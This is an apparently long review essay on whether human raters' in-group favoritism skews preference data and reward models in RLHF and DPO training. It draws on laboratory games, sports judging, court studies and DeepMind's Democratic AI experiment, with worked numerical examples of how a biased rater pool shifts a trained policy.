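# In-group favoritism in human raters and its effect on learned AI preferences

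## Raters, reward models and what counts as favoritism

In-group favoritism means judging the same thing more kindly when it benefits people like oneself. Psychologists and economists have studied it at a boys' summer camp, in laboratory games, and in courts, sports and workplaces. It matters for AI because developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better. The people who make these judgments, called raters, annotators or labelers, have their own nationalities, religions and politics, and some of the answers they compare would benefit one group more than another.

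Suppose two districts, A and B, both want the 100 free places on a city's job-training course, and a user asks a chatbot how to divide them. One answer recommends 60 for A because more people there are out of work. The other recommends 60 for B because its residents have waited longer. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, of whom 80 live in A and 20 in B. Among the A raters, 56 (70 percent) choose the answer that helps A, and among the B raters, 12 (60 percent) choose the answer that helps B. The tally is 64 to 36 in favor of A. With 50 raters from each district, the same percentages would have given 55 to 45.

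### From a vote to a model's behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such votes to shape a language model's behavior. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts with answers that people had compared for the second, and 31,000 prompts for the third.

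Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the rater chose. That record captures very little of the rater's thinking. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer, on an eight-point scale, but reduced the response to a win or loss before training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which deals with the conditions raters work under, treats a shift in the rater as a problem for training once it enters the recorded label. The same test applies to favoritism. An A rater's warmth toward district A harms the model only if it changes which answer the rater chooses.

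To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. The score difference equals the log-odds of the choice, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of that choice. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so for the two course answers, taken on their own, the best fit is a gap of $\ln(64/36)$, or about 0.58, in favor of district A. The formula has one score per answer and doesn't include who did the rating, so the choices of the 80 A raters and the 20 B raters count as 100 noisy readings of a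 single quality. A real reward model is also trained on thousands of other pairs, and it learns which features of a text tend to go with winning, so that it can score answers nobody has rated.

The language model in training is called the policy, and one can think of it as a distribution over possible answers. The last step looks for the policy that earns the highest average score, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before preference training:

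$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers add the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to produce bad answers that score well.

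The problem has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything adds up to one. This makes it easy to see what the penalty does to a skew. If the reference model gave the two course answers equal odds, a gap of 0.58 leaves the trained policy choosing the A answer over the B answer 64 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, which simply reproduces the vote. At $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 76 percent. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 99.7 percent. A looser penalty turns a modest majority among the raters into something close to a rule. (Actual training runs only approximate the optimum, so these are figures for the idealized case.)

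Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer against the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the same penalty strength $\beta$, so it fits a reward implicitly.

Neither route gives the training process a way to determine why a rater chose as they did. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) notes, for example, that if raters keep favoring answers signed with names that signal one demographic group, the training objective treats the signature as a mark of quality.

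How much this matters depends on who the raters are. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites earlier findings that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's raters and that Anthropic's were largely white. Neither pool looks much like the world's chatbot users. AI models now supply a good part of the preference data too, though companies still prize human data, and Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest models. His rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI-made preferences have little noise but more bias. His view of human preferences seems right when raters lean in many directions and their biases cancel out, but much less safe when four out of five raters live in district A.

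### Four reasons for the same vote

A rater from group A who picks the answer that benefits group A may be favoring their group. They could also be acting from self-interest, an opinion about fairness, or knowledge that other raters don't have. The preference pair looks the same in every case, though a developer would want to treat the cases quite differently.

If a retired resident of A will never attend the course and has no relatives who might, but still prefers the answer that gives more places to the neighbors, that is pure favoritism toward the group. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, review how experimenters isolate it. In the point-allocation tasks devised by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, participants divide points between other people, whom they know only by a code number and a group label, and can't give any to themselves. Everett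 and colleagues also separate two motives that can produce the same behavior. People may care more about the welfare of their own group (a preference), or they may expect group members to return the favor (a belief). The second motive should be weak for someone rating chatbot answers, since the beneficiaries will never learn who favored them.

An unemployed resident of A who plans to apply for a place has a simpler reason, self-interest, which would disappear if the course were full. Self-interest and in-group favoritism are hard to separate psychologically. *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* describes a social identity account in which identifying with a group aligns a person's interests with the group's, so that helping a fellow member becomes a little like helping oneself. An experimenter can still separate the two by making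 sure that raters' choices don't affect what they themselves receive.

Opinions are harder to separate from favoritism. Some A raters may sincerely believe that need should count for more than time spent waiting, and they would say so even if district B had the higher unemployment. People in the same district, party or church often share such views, so a difference of opinion can appear in the data as a difference between groups. In *When Ingroups Aren’t “In”*, Hawkins and Nosek (2012) found that political views could be mistaken for religious loyalty in charitable donations. Christians gave more readily to religious charities than non-religious people did, but conservative Christians did so more than liberal ones, and how participants perceived each charity's politics accounted for the difference.

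In chatbot training, the closest parallel to in-group favoritism is what *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls self-agreement, in which a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief prefers the answer that endorses it. This need not benefit any group. The paper conjectures that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

Raters may also favor their own group because they know something relevant about it. A B rater may know that the only other training center in B closed last winter, which neither answer mentions and which strengthens B's claim. A correction that removed this kind of favoritism would discard information and make the model worse. Whether a developer should want raters to use such knowledge depends on what the raters are for, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possible roles. Local knowledge is the reason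 to hire raters if they are there to supply evidence that the designers could not get for themselves, but it is irrelevant if they merely stand in for the designers. In the third role, raters have some authority of their own as representatives of the community, and favoring their own group starts to look more like representation than error. People who disagree about whether in-group favoritism needs correcting may be disagreeing about which role raters should have.

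Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often respond without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistency they found leaned in particular directions, so we can't assume that it merely dilutes any favoritism in the data, as random votes would.

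### Measuring it

The obvious measure, how highly A raters score the answer that helps A, is no good by itself. They may be generous people, or the answer may be excellent. What gives favoritism away is a pattern across both groups of raters and both beneficiaries (the groups that stand to gain), which statisticians call an interaction. Take A's rating minus B's rating of the outcome that helps A. Then subtract A's rating minus B's rating of the outcome that helps B. With invented ratings on a ten-point scale:

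| | A raters | B raters | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that helps A | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer that helps B | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The interaction is 3 − (−1) = 4. If the B raters become stricter and take two points off every rating, their ratings fall to 3 and 5 and the differences in the last column become 5 and 1, but the interaction is still 4. If the groups differ only in strictness, the interaction is zero. For example, when A raters give 8 and 7 and B raters give 5 and 4, it is 3 − 3 = 0. A difference in quality between the answers also cancels, because it raises or lowers both groups' ratings of the same answer, and each row compares the groups on one answer.

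If each rating is the sum of the rater group's general level, the answer's quality, and a bonus ($f_A$ or $f_B$) when the answer helps the rater's own group, then the general levels and quality terms cancel, leaving only $f_A + f_B$.

The interaction can also be computed from preference pairs, which contain no ratings. If each group of raters has its own Bradley-Terry scores, the interaction equals the log-odds that an A rater picks the A answer minus the log-odds that a B rater picks it. In the course example, A raters pick the A answer 70 percent of the time (log-odds of 0.85) and B raters pick it 40 percent of the time (log-odds of −0.41), so the interaction is about 1.25.

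Job ratings are a real example of the crossed pattern. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) pooled 74 studies of white raters and 14 of black raters. The correlation between a worker's race and the rating was 0.183 for white raters and −0.220 for black raters. Because the signs are opposite, a difference in overall strictness between the two groups of raters cannot explain the result.

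The measure has limitations, some of which matter a good deal for AI training. Because it returns only the sum $f_A + f_B$, it can't be used to tell which group is showing favoritism. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) has the same limitation. It found that basketball players had more fouls called against them when the officiating crew was of the opposite race, but states that its results do not show whether white or black referees were responsible.

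A bias that both groups share cancels out when the groups are compared. In *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023) found average in-group bias close to zero across some 5 million criminal cases, but they point out that Muslim and non-Muslim judges could all be treating Muslim defendants badly without the comparison revealing it. Shared bias is the worrying case for a reward model, because it shifts the pooled vote and no raters with the opposite bias offset it. Ferrara and colleagues prove a similar result for preference votes. Under their model, if there is enough overlap in what the raters judged, the votes determine how biased each rater is relative to the others but not the level of bias they share, so the votes can't distinguish an answer that deserves its wins from one that every rater is biased toward.

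An average of zero can also hide strong biases that point in different directions. In *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, Yoresh and Zou (2026) went back to India's criminal courts and estimated the bias of individual judges. Within the same court, having a judge at the 75th percentile of bias instead of the 25th raised the chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points for defendants who shared the judge's religion, which is 45 percent of the average acquittal rate. A preference dataset could be skewed in the same way if a few raters supply most of the votes, even when its group averages show no bias.

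Finally, group differences in self-interest, shared opinions or local knowledge produce an interaction just as favoritism does. Experimenters can separate these causes from favoritism only through the design of the study. They can give the raters no stake in the outcome, keep every argument fixed while swapping the names of the beneficiaries, or invent groups that nobody knows anything about.

We need evidence on whether raters favor their own group once other explanations are ruled out, and whether they do so when judging AI answers as well as when allocating points or calling fouls. We also need to know whether training passes this favoritism on, and how much, since a reward model is trained only on pooled choices. The remedies to test are reweighting (counting some raters' judgments more than others' to correct the make-up of the pool), recruiting more varied raters, and asking raters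 to be impartial, for instance by choosing as if they did not know which district they lived in. Few studies trace favoritism from real people through to a trained model's behavior. Laboratory games can show that people favor their own group but don't test the effect on a reward model, and training runs on simulated votes have to assume the favoritism they start from.

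## Laboratory games and professional judging

Researchers either create groups in a laboratory or study officials who must judge insiders and outsiders by the same standard, to see whether people favor their own group when nothing else would explain it. Both kinds of study test only the link between a person's group and their judgment, and neither involves AI.

### Groups made from nothing

In the early 1970s Henri Tajfel, who devised the point-allocation tasks, wanted to know how little it takes for people to discriminate. He planned to create groups with almost no meaning and then add meaning until discrimination appeared. He and his colleagues split participants at random into two groups, on a trivial pretext such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. Each participant then chose from matrices, rows of paired numbers in which every pair fixes the points for one member of each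 group. A well-known matrix, with every second column left out, looks like this:

| In-group member | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group member | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |

The right-hand end gives the participant's own group the most points, 19, and also produces the largest total. Someone who cares about equality picks the middle. The left-hand end gives the in-group member 12 fewer points than the right-hand end and appeals only to a person who wants their group to come out ahead. Tajfel's participants were fair to a considerable degree, but even before he had given the groups any meaning, they also leaned toward choices that put their own group ahead, even when this meant fewer points for it.

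The procedure doesn't rule out the hope of a returned favor, because participants knew that other people's choices would decide their own points.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 experiments and compared games where players could expect favors to be returned with games where they couldn't. Overall, people treated in-group members better than outsiders by d = 0.32, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen gift to an in-group member is larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outsider about 59 percent of the time. The effect was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on what the other does. It was 0.19, or about 55 percent on the same scale, in settings such as dictator games, where one player decides what the other gets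 and the other can't return the favor. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to explain a good part of the favoritism in games, but not all of it. The lower figure is the better guide to AI rating, because raters can't expect repayment either.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran an experiment with 18,411 people. Each participant made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. For each decision, they had 10 units of money and chose how much to give their partner, who received double that amount. Two players who give everything end up with 20 each, but either one would earn more by keeping the 10. The partner was sometimes a compatriot, sometimes a foreigner whose nationality the participant knew, and sometimes a person the participant knew nothing about.

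In a prisoner's dilemma that Romano and colleagues ran in 42 nations, participants gave more to compatriots. The difference was statistically significant in 39 nations and in the same direction in the other three. The average effect was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. It was about as large when choices were private as when participants expected them to be published online. Romano and colleagues attribute the effect to goodwill toward compatriots rather than hostility toward foreigners, though they add that the game is poorly suited to detecting hostility because players cannot harm anyone. Most participants played for hypothetical money, but paying a random subset in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference.

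National favoritism varied far more among people within a country than between countries, so a developer hoping to avoid it would have trouble finding a country with less partial raters.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) report a much larger figure for arbitrary groups in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*. They sorted 1,850 people by their answers in a color identification task, then had each of them compete against a member of the other group for a cash bonus. Participants then made dozens of choices between a selfish option, which paid them the most, and a prosocial option, which cost them something but raised the other player's payment by more. The odds of a prosocial choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. At that ratio, someone who chose the prosocial option 20 percent of the time with outsiders would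 choose it 53 percent of the time with insiders. Favoritism appeared in every country, though its size varied a good deal.

An odds ratio of 4.57 looks high next to a d of 0.19. Several features of the study probably raised it. Unlike Tajfel's groups, these had competed with each other, and every decision screen showed the other player's group. The statistical model also estimates a separate baseline generosity for each person, and when people differ as much as these did, such a model produces larger odds ratios than a simple comparison of the pooled choices. I read the number as a sign of how strong favoritism can become after a mild contest between groups, not as a typical value.

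The generous participants showed more favoritism than the selfish ones (an odds ratio of 1.36 for the interaction), although the pattern reversed in some countries. Earlier experiments on generosity and favoritism had mixed results, with some finding a positive relation, some a negative one and some none. If the result holds, selecting raters for kindness would not remove the bias.

In *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues (2015) had students in Bonn and Erfurt play ten rounds with people from their own city and ten with people from the other, for real money and with a new partner every round. In the first experiment, with 72 participants, favoritism was absent in round one and emerged mainly after round ten, when the partners' group changed. Over the whole session, participants gave people from their own city 0.70 of a unit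 more, out of 10, than people from the other. Dorrough and colleagues conclude that favoritism sometimes appears only once people have both groups in mind. A preference pair in which one answer helps district A and the other helps district B shows the rater both groups at once. Scoring a single answer might provoke less favoritism, though this experiment didn't test ratings.

### People who favor outsiders

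A small average effect is compatible with many people doing the reverse. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, reanalyzed the 42-nation data and found that 48 percent of participants had given more to compatriots, 32 percent had given more to foreigners and strangers, and 20 percent had made no distinction. Some people in each of the first two groups must be there by chance, because each person made only four decisions about compatriots, and someone who varied their gifts at random would usually end up in one of those groups. Even so, raters from one country clearly wouldn't vote as a bloc.

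The paper's main experiment used a contest instead of a gift. An attacker and a defender each start with 10 units and pay some into a pool that neither gets back. If the attacker pays in more, the attacker takes whatever the defender has left. The 12,863 participants, from 51 countries, spent more against compatriots than against foreigners, both in attack and in defense, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In a further experiment, 400 people in the United Kingdom trusted fellow citizens with more money than foreigners and also attacked them harder. Neither tendency predicted the other. People who felt they were competing with compatriots for scarce resources showed more of this hostility.

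The direction of a rater's bias may therefore depend on the question. A rater from district A might favor A when an answer divides places between districts, but judge a neighbor harshly when an answer decides which applicant from A gets the last place.

Status can also reverse favoritism. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji argued that members of disadvantaged groups sometimes come to accept the social order as fair, along with the low opinion others have of them. They may then view the advantaged group more favorably than their own. Much of the evidence comes from implicit association tests, which measure how readily people pair faces from each group with pleasant or unpleasant words, and psychologists still disagree about how to interpret the results. In a 1997 experiment by Jost, 132 Yale students wrote down their thoughts on a topic and then decided what the work was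 worth. Women paid themselves less than men did, although two judges who didn't know the writers' gender saw no difference in quality. This evidence is only indirect, because the women were valuing their own work and not their group's.

Out-group favoritism can hide bias in the crossed comparison of raters and beneficiaries, because the comparison measures the sum $f_A + f_B$. Suppose A has the higher status, A raters add two points to the answer that helps A, and B raters take two points off the answer that helps B. Then $f_A = 2$ and $f_B = -2$, so the interaction is zero and the data look free of favoritism, even though both groups push the result toward A.

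### Officials with a duty to be fair

Players in laboratory games are free to give more to members of their own group. Referees, judges and examiners are supposed to treat everyone alike, and they have training and a reputation to protect, so their decisions show whether favoritism persists when people have a duty to be fair. Sports are especially useful because several judges often score the same performance, so differences between their scores can't be due to the quality of the performance.

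Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, collected 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow. Each judge on a panel comes from a different country and scores every run from 0 to 100, under rules that explicitly require impartiality between nations. The researchers compared the compatriot judge's score with the other judges' scores for the same run, adjusting for each judge's strictness that season. In the years when every score counted toward the average, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges did. They also gave a compatriot the highest score on a five-person panel about 28 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

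Judges rarely disagree by much, so even a third of a point out of 100 matters. The standard deviation of the scores for a single run was a little over two points, and the bias was 16 percent of that in men's competitions and 29 percent in men's finals. Krumer and colleagues put the corresponding figures for other sports between 24 percent, in dressage, and 47 percent, in figure skating.

These percentages can be converted into votes. Suppose a judge chooses between two equally good performances, one by a compatriot, and marks are normally distributed around true quality. If the bias is $b$ standard deviations, the compatriot wins with probability $\Phi(b/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and the $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the scatter in both marks.

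| Sport | Bias, in standard deviations | Compatriot wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeski, men | 0.16 | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Dressage | 0.24 | 56.7% | 0.27 |
| Freeski, men's finals | 0.29 | 58.1% | 0.33 |
| Figure skating | 0.47 | 63.0% | 0.53 |

If all the raters in a pool were compatriots of one contestant and as biased as figure skating judges, an even contest would split 63 to 37 in that contestant's favor, almost the same as the 64 to 36 split on the job-training course.

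Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, measured how much a figure skater gains from having a compatriot on the judging panel. Panels change between events, so the same skater has a compatriot judge only some of the time. Host countries tend to include their own judges, and skaters may perform better at home, which could inflate the estimated bias. However, controlling for home country and region reduced it by only about 10 percent.

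Skaters received higher marks for execution and artistic quality when a compatriot was on the judging panel. Their base values, which officials derive from a formula, were no higher, and their deductions for obvious faults such as falls were no smaller, which suggests that they had not simply skated better on those days. The bias was also largest in ice dancing, where judges have fewer jumps to assess and more room for personal taste.

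Other judges' marks rose too when a compatriot sat on the panel. By Zitzewitz's earlier estimates, 25 to 30 percent of the total advantage came from the compatriot judge and the rest from colleagues. He suspects vote trading of the kind alleged at the 2002 Olympics, where a French judge initially said that her federation had pressed her to support a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for a French couple. If judges do trade votes, comparing a compatriot judge with the rest of the panel understates the damage, because the yardstick is itself biased. (Hiding which judge gave which mark did not reduce the advantage.)

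Ski jumping judges show a milder bias. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski compared marks for the same jumps over seven seasons and again found significant favoritism, which was larger among judges from more corrupt countries. They found no effect on the other judges' marks, although earlier research had concluded that ski jumping judges partly compensate for a colleague's bias. Lyngstad, using World Cup data from other seasons as well, confirmed the favoritism but considered it too small to matter much for results. Small biases can still decide close contests. According to Science Norway, Halvor Egner Granerud lost a world title by half a point in December 2020, though that doesn't show that he lost because of bias.

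How each sport picks its judges may help explain the difference. Zitzewitz found that skating's national federations tended to pick the judges who had shown the most national bias, while ski jumping's central body picked those who had shown the least.

Basketball referees have little time to think strategically when making a call. The National Basketball Association (NBA) assigns its three-person crews without regard to the players' race, so the racial make-up of the crews a player meets is more or less random. Over 13 seasons, Price and Wolfers found a racial bias of as much as 4 percent of a player's fouls, enough to change the outcome of an appreciable number of games. The league disputed the claim when it first circulated, according to BYU, Price's university, but the study later passed review at a leading economics journal.

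For *Endophilia or Exophobia* (2016), Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh created the random variation themselves. They left students' names on some final exams at Maastricht University and removed them from others before the graders saw them. The experiment covered 1,495 exams, 25 courses and 42 graders, according to UT Austin's news release *Who You Know* (2013). The Dutch university suited the experiment because about half its students and a fifth of its academic staff were German.

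The exams without names provide a baseline that the crossed comparison lacks. Suppose, using invented marks, that a German grader gives German students an average of 70 without names and 73 with them, and gives Dutch students 70 either way. The three-point gap is favoritism toward Germans. If the German students had stayed at 70 and the Dutch had dropped to 67, the same gap would reflect hostility toward the Dutch. On average, the Maastricht graders favored students of their own nationality, did not mark down the others, and showed neither favoritism nor discrimination by gender. However, an earlier version of the paper (Feld and colleagues, 2013) reports that individual graders varied in how they treated both nationality and gender.

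The evidence from courts is the most divided. Shayo and Zussman (2011), in *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, studied Israeli small-claims cases from 2000 to 2004, which were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. A claim was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge shared the plaintiff's ethnicity, and the bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year. Ash and colleagues, by contrast, found an average bias close to zero in India's criminal courts. The two court systems differ in too many ways to identify why the results differ, but the link with terrorism fits the laboratory finding that favoritism grows when groups compete.

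### From games and courts to AI ratings

Laboratory games measure giving: participants who give a compatriot an extra unit want the compatriot to have it, and no standard of quality makes that choice wrong. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has to decide which is better, and for most requests, such as fixing a piece of code, neither answer benefits a recognizable group. The games are most relevant when the answers divide something between groups. Choosing between an answer that gives 60 places to group A and one that gives 60 to group B is close to choosing from one of Tajfel's matrices, especially if the rater has no stake in the outcome.

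Professional judging is closer to the rater's job, since judges and raters are both told to evaluate fairly. But a skating judge knows every competitor's country, while a rater may have to infer from the text who would benefit. Judges also work under public scrutiny and sometimes under pressure from a national federation. An anonymous rater has less to fear or gain from favoritism, so the bias in AI ratings could be larger or smaller than the bias measured in sports.

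The finding about subjective marks seems more likely to carry over. If raters behave like skating judges, their favoritism should be weak when an answer is plainly right or wrong and stronger when they judge tone, fairness or the merits of a political argument. Favoritism should also matter most in close comparisons. A bias as large as figure skating's raises an insider's chance of winning an even contest from 50 to 63 percent. If the outsider performs two standard deviations better, the insider's chance rises only from 8 to 14 percent.

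Freeski allows only one judge per country, a protection that a pool of human raters for AI may lack. When all five scores counted, a judge's extra 0.365 points for a compatriot added only about 0.07 to the average. In the job-training example, 80 of the 100 raters live in district A, so the total would reflect four-fifths of any bias they share.

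## Experiments in which raters gain or lose by what the AI learns

Unlike skating judges and examiners, who don't receive the medals or degrees they help award, some people who train AI have a personal stake in what it learns. One example is the unemployed A rater who hopes for a place on the job-training course. Experimenters have given people such stakes to see whether they use their influence over an AI for their own benefit. A personal stake can mask favoritism toward a group, but one of these projects goes further than the laboratory games by following people's choices into a trained system.

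### An AI trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to divide money among the players of a game and rewarded it for winning the players' votes (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). As in RLHF, the training used a model of what people would choose in place of the people themselves, although the network isn't a chatbot.

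Four players play ten rounds. In each round, the "head" player receives 10 coins and the three "tail" players receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the version of the game. The head is chosen at random. Players choose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent and is then divided among them by a redistribution scheme. The researchers used three standard schemes for comparison. The strict egalitarian scheme gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian scheme gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a tail player who gives 2 out of 2 earns as much as a head player who gives 10 out of 10.

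An example shows why choosing a scheme is difficult. Suppose the tail players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The table gives the number of coins each player has at the end of the round, including any they kept. The last row is an extreme scheme added for illustration.

| Scheme | Head, if contributing 10 | Head, if keeping 10 | Each tail, if head contributes | Each tail, if head keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
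| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Everything to the tails | 0 | 10 | 8.5 | 3.2 |

The tail players do best when the head player contributes, but only the libertarian scheme makes contributing worthwhile for the head player, and it gives the tail players none of the benefit. In a first experiment with 756 people, head players largely followed these incentives. Their contributions rose over the rounds under the libertarian scheme, fell under the strict egalitarian one and stayed flat under the liberal egalitarian one.

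To find a better scheme, Koster and colleagues first collected about 4,000 people's games and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed. They also gave these simulated players a voting rule. In the early data, the best guide to a person's vote was how much each scheme had paid that person, relative to the coins they started with. A simulated player therefore votes for scheme A over scheme B with probability

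$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma\big(1.4\,(g_A - g_B)\big)$$

where $g$ is the player's own payout divided by their own starting coins, added up over the ten rounds. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that each voter has a private set of scores, and those scores measure personal gain.

The rule favors poorer players regardless of how many there are. For a tail player who starts with 2 coins, one extra coin of payout adds half a unit to $g$, which raises the log-odds of a favorable vote by 0.7. Taking that coin from the head player lowers the head player's log-odds by only 0.14. Training a network to win these votes would therefore favor shifting money toward the tail players even if there were only one of them.

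The researchers then trained the network with reinforcement learning. Over 10,000 updates using simulated games, it adjusted how it divided the fund to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme, the strongest of the standard rivals. The researchers then tested it on new people, added those people's games to the data and trained again. Like the liberal egalitarian scheme, the final version rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

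In the tests, real players spent ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a bonus game. A scheme that got three of the four votes had a 75 percent chance of being used. Nobody can gain by voting insincerely under that rule, so the votes are better evidence of what people wanted than most ratings are.

The AI's scheme won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8 percent against the libertarian and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also breaks the votes down by how many coins each tail player received:

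| Coins per tail player (head always gets 10) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% |

The paper's figure of 54.5 percent for the AI's narrowest win is based on 1,744 votes, but the counts behind the last column add up to 1,768, which would make it 53.8 percent. The win comes largely from games in which everyone started equal. When the tail players had only 2 coins, most voters preferred the liberal egalitarian scheme.

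Koster and colleagues plot the votes of head and tail players separately but give numbers only for the two groups combined. Those numbers rule out the simplest kind of class voting, in which all the tail players always back one scheme and the head player always backs the other, because each scheme would then get either 75 or 25 percent of the votes. Koster and colleagues still call the voting "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". When players answered questions about the two schemes after the vote, the best predictor of a person's vote was which scheme they thought would be better for them individually. Their views on which was fairer, or better for everyone, also predicted votes, but more weakly.

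### Why the scheme for the majority lost

One version of the AI took nearly everything from the head player, as might be expected of an AI trained to win votes when poorer voters outnumber rich ones three to one. This version was a second network, which the researchers trained for comparison on simulated players who changed their contributions from round to round in whatever direction earned them more. These players were selfish only when contributing. They voted by the same rule as the simulated players modeled on people, so the two networks' training differed in how the players contributed, not in how they voted.

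When players started with unequal sums, the second network paid out mainly to the tail players and little to the head player. Real head players quickly stopped contributing, which leaves each tail player with 3.2 coins instead of the 8.5 the scheme seemed to offer (last row of the worked example). Groups earned less overall than under the human-trained scheme, which 57.2 percent of 736 players preferred. That figure was 55.4 percent when tail players started with 2 coins, and there was no preference when everyone started with 10.

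The second network probably learned something so self-defeating because its simulated players were too slow to stop contributing. The researchers had set them to settle into their final behavior near the end of the ten rounds, so a simulated head player might keep contributing for several rounds after a real one had stopped.

The head player was protected by having something to withhold, so this result doesn't show that training on real human behavior protects minorities in general. The 20 raters from district B have no such leverage. If the chatbot learns to send most of the course places to district A, the residents of B can't shrink the number of places in protest, and the majority has no self-interested reason to treat them better. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a majority over a minority. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the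 disadvantaged players are also the more numerous, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective.

In a final experiment, the researchers trained 61 former players to act as referees who divided the fund by hand, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a new group of players, 62.4 percent preferred the AI's scheme to the human referee's. The referees hadn't rewarded the tail players enough for giving generously when they had very little. If an AI can serve its voters' interests better than a person paid to do so, it will probably serve a lopsided set of voters just as well. This may soon matter outside games. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers are also using machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

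The experiment covers more of the steps from human choices to a trained system than any game or sports study, but it tests self-interest instead of in-group favoritism in those choices. The head and tail positions were arbitrary, and a tail player who voted to help the tail players was also voting to increase their own earnings.

### Paying to teach an AI fairness

In Koster's game, people mostly voted for what paid them. Psychologists and computer scientists at Washington University in St. Louis found something different in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

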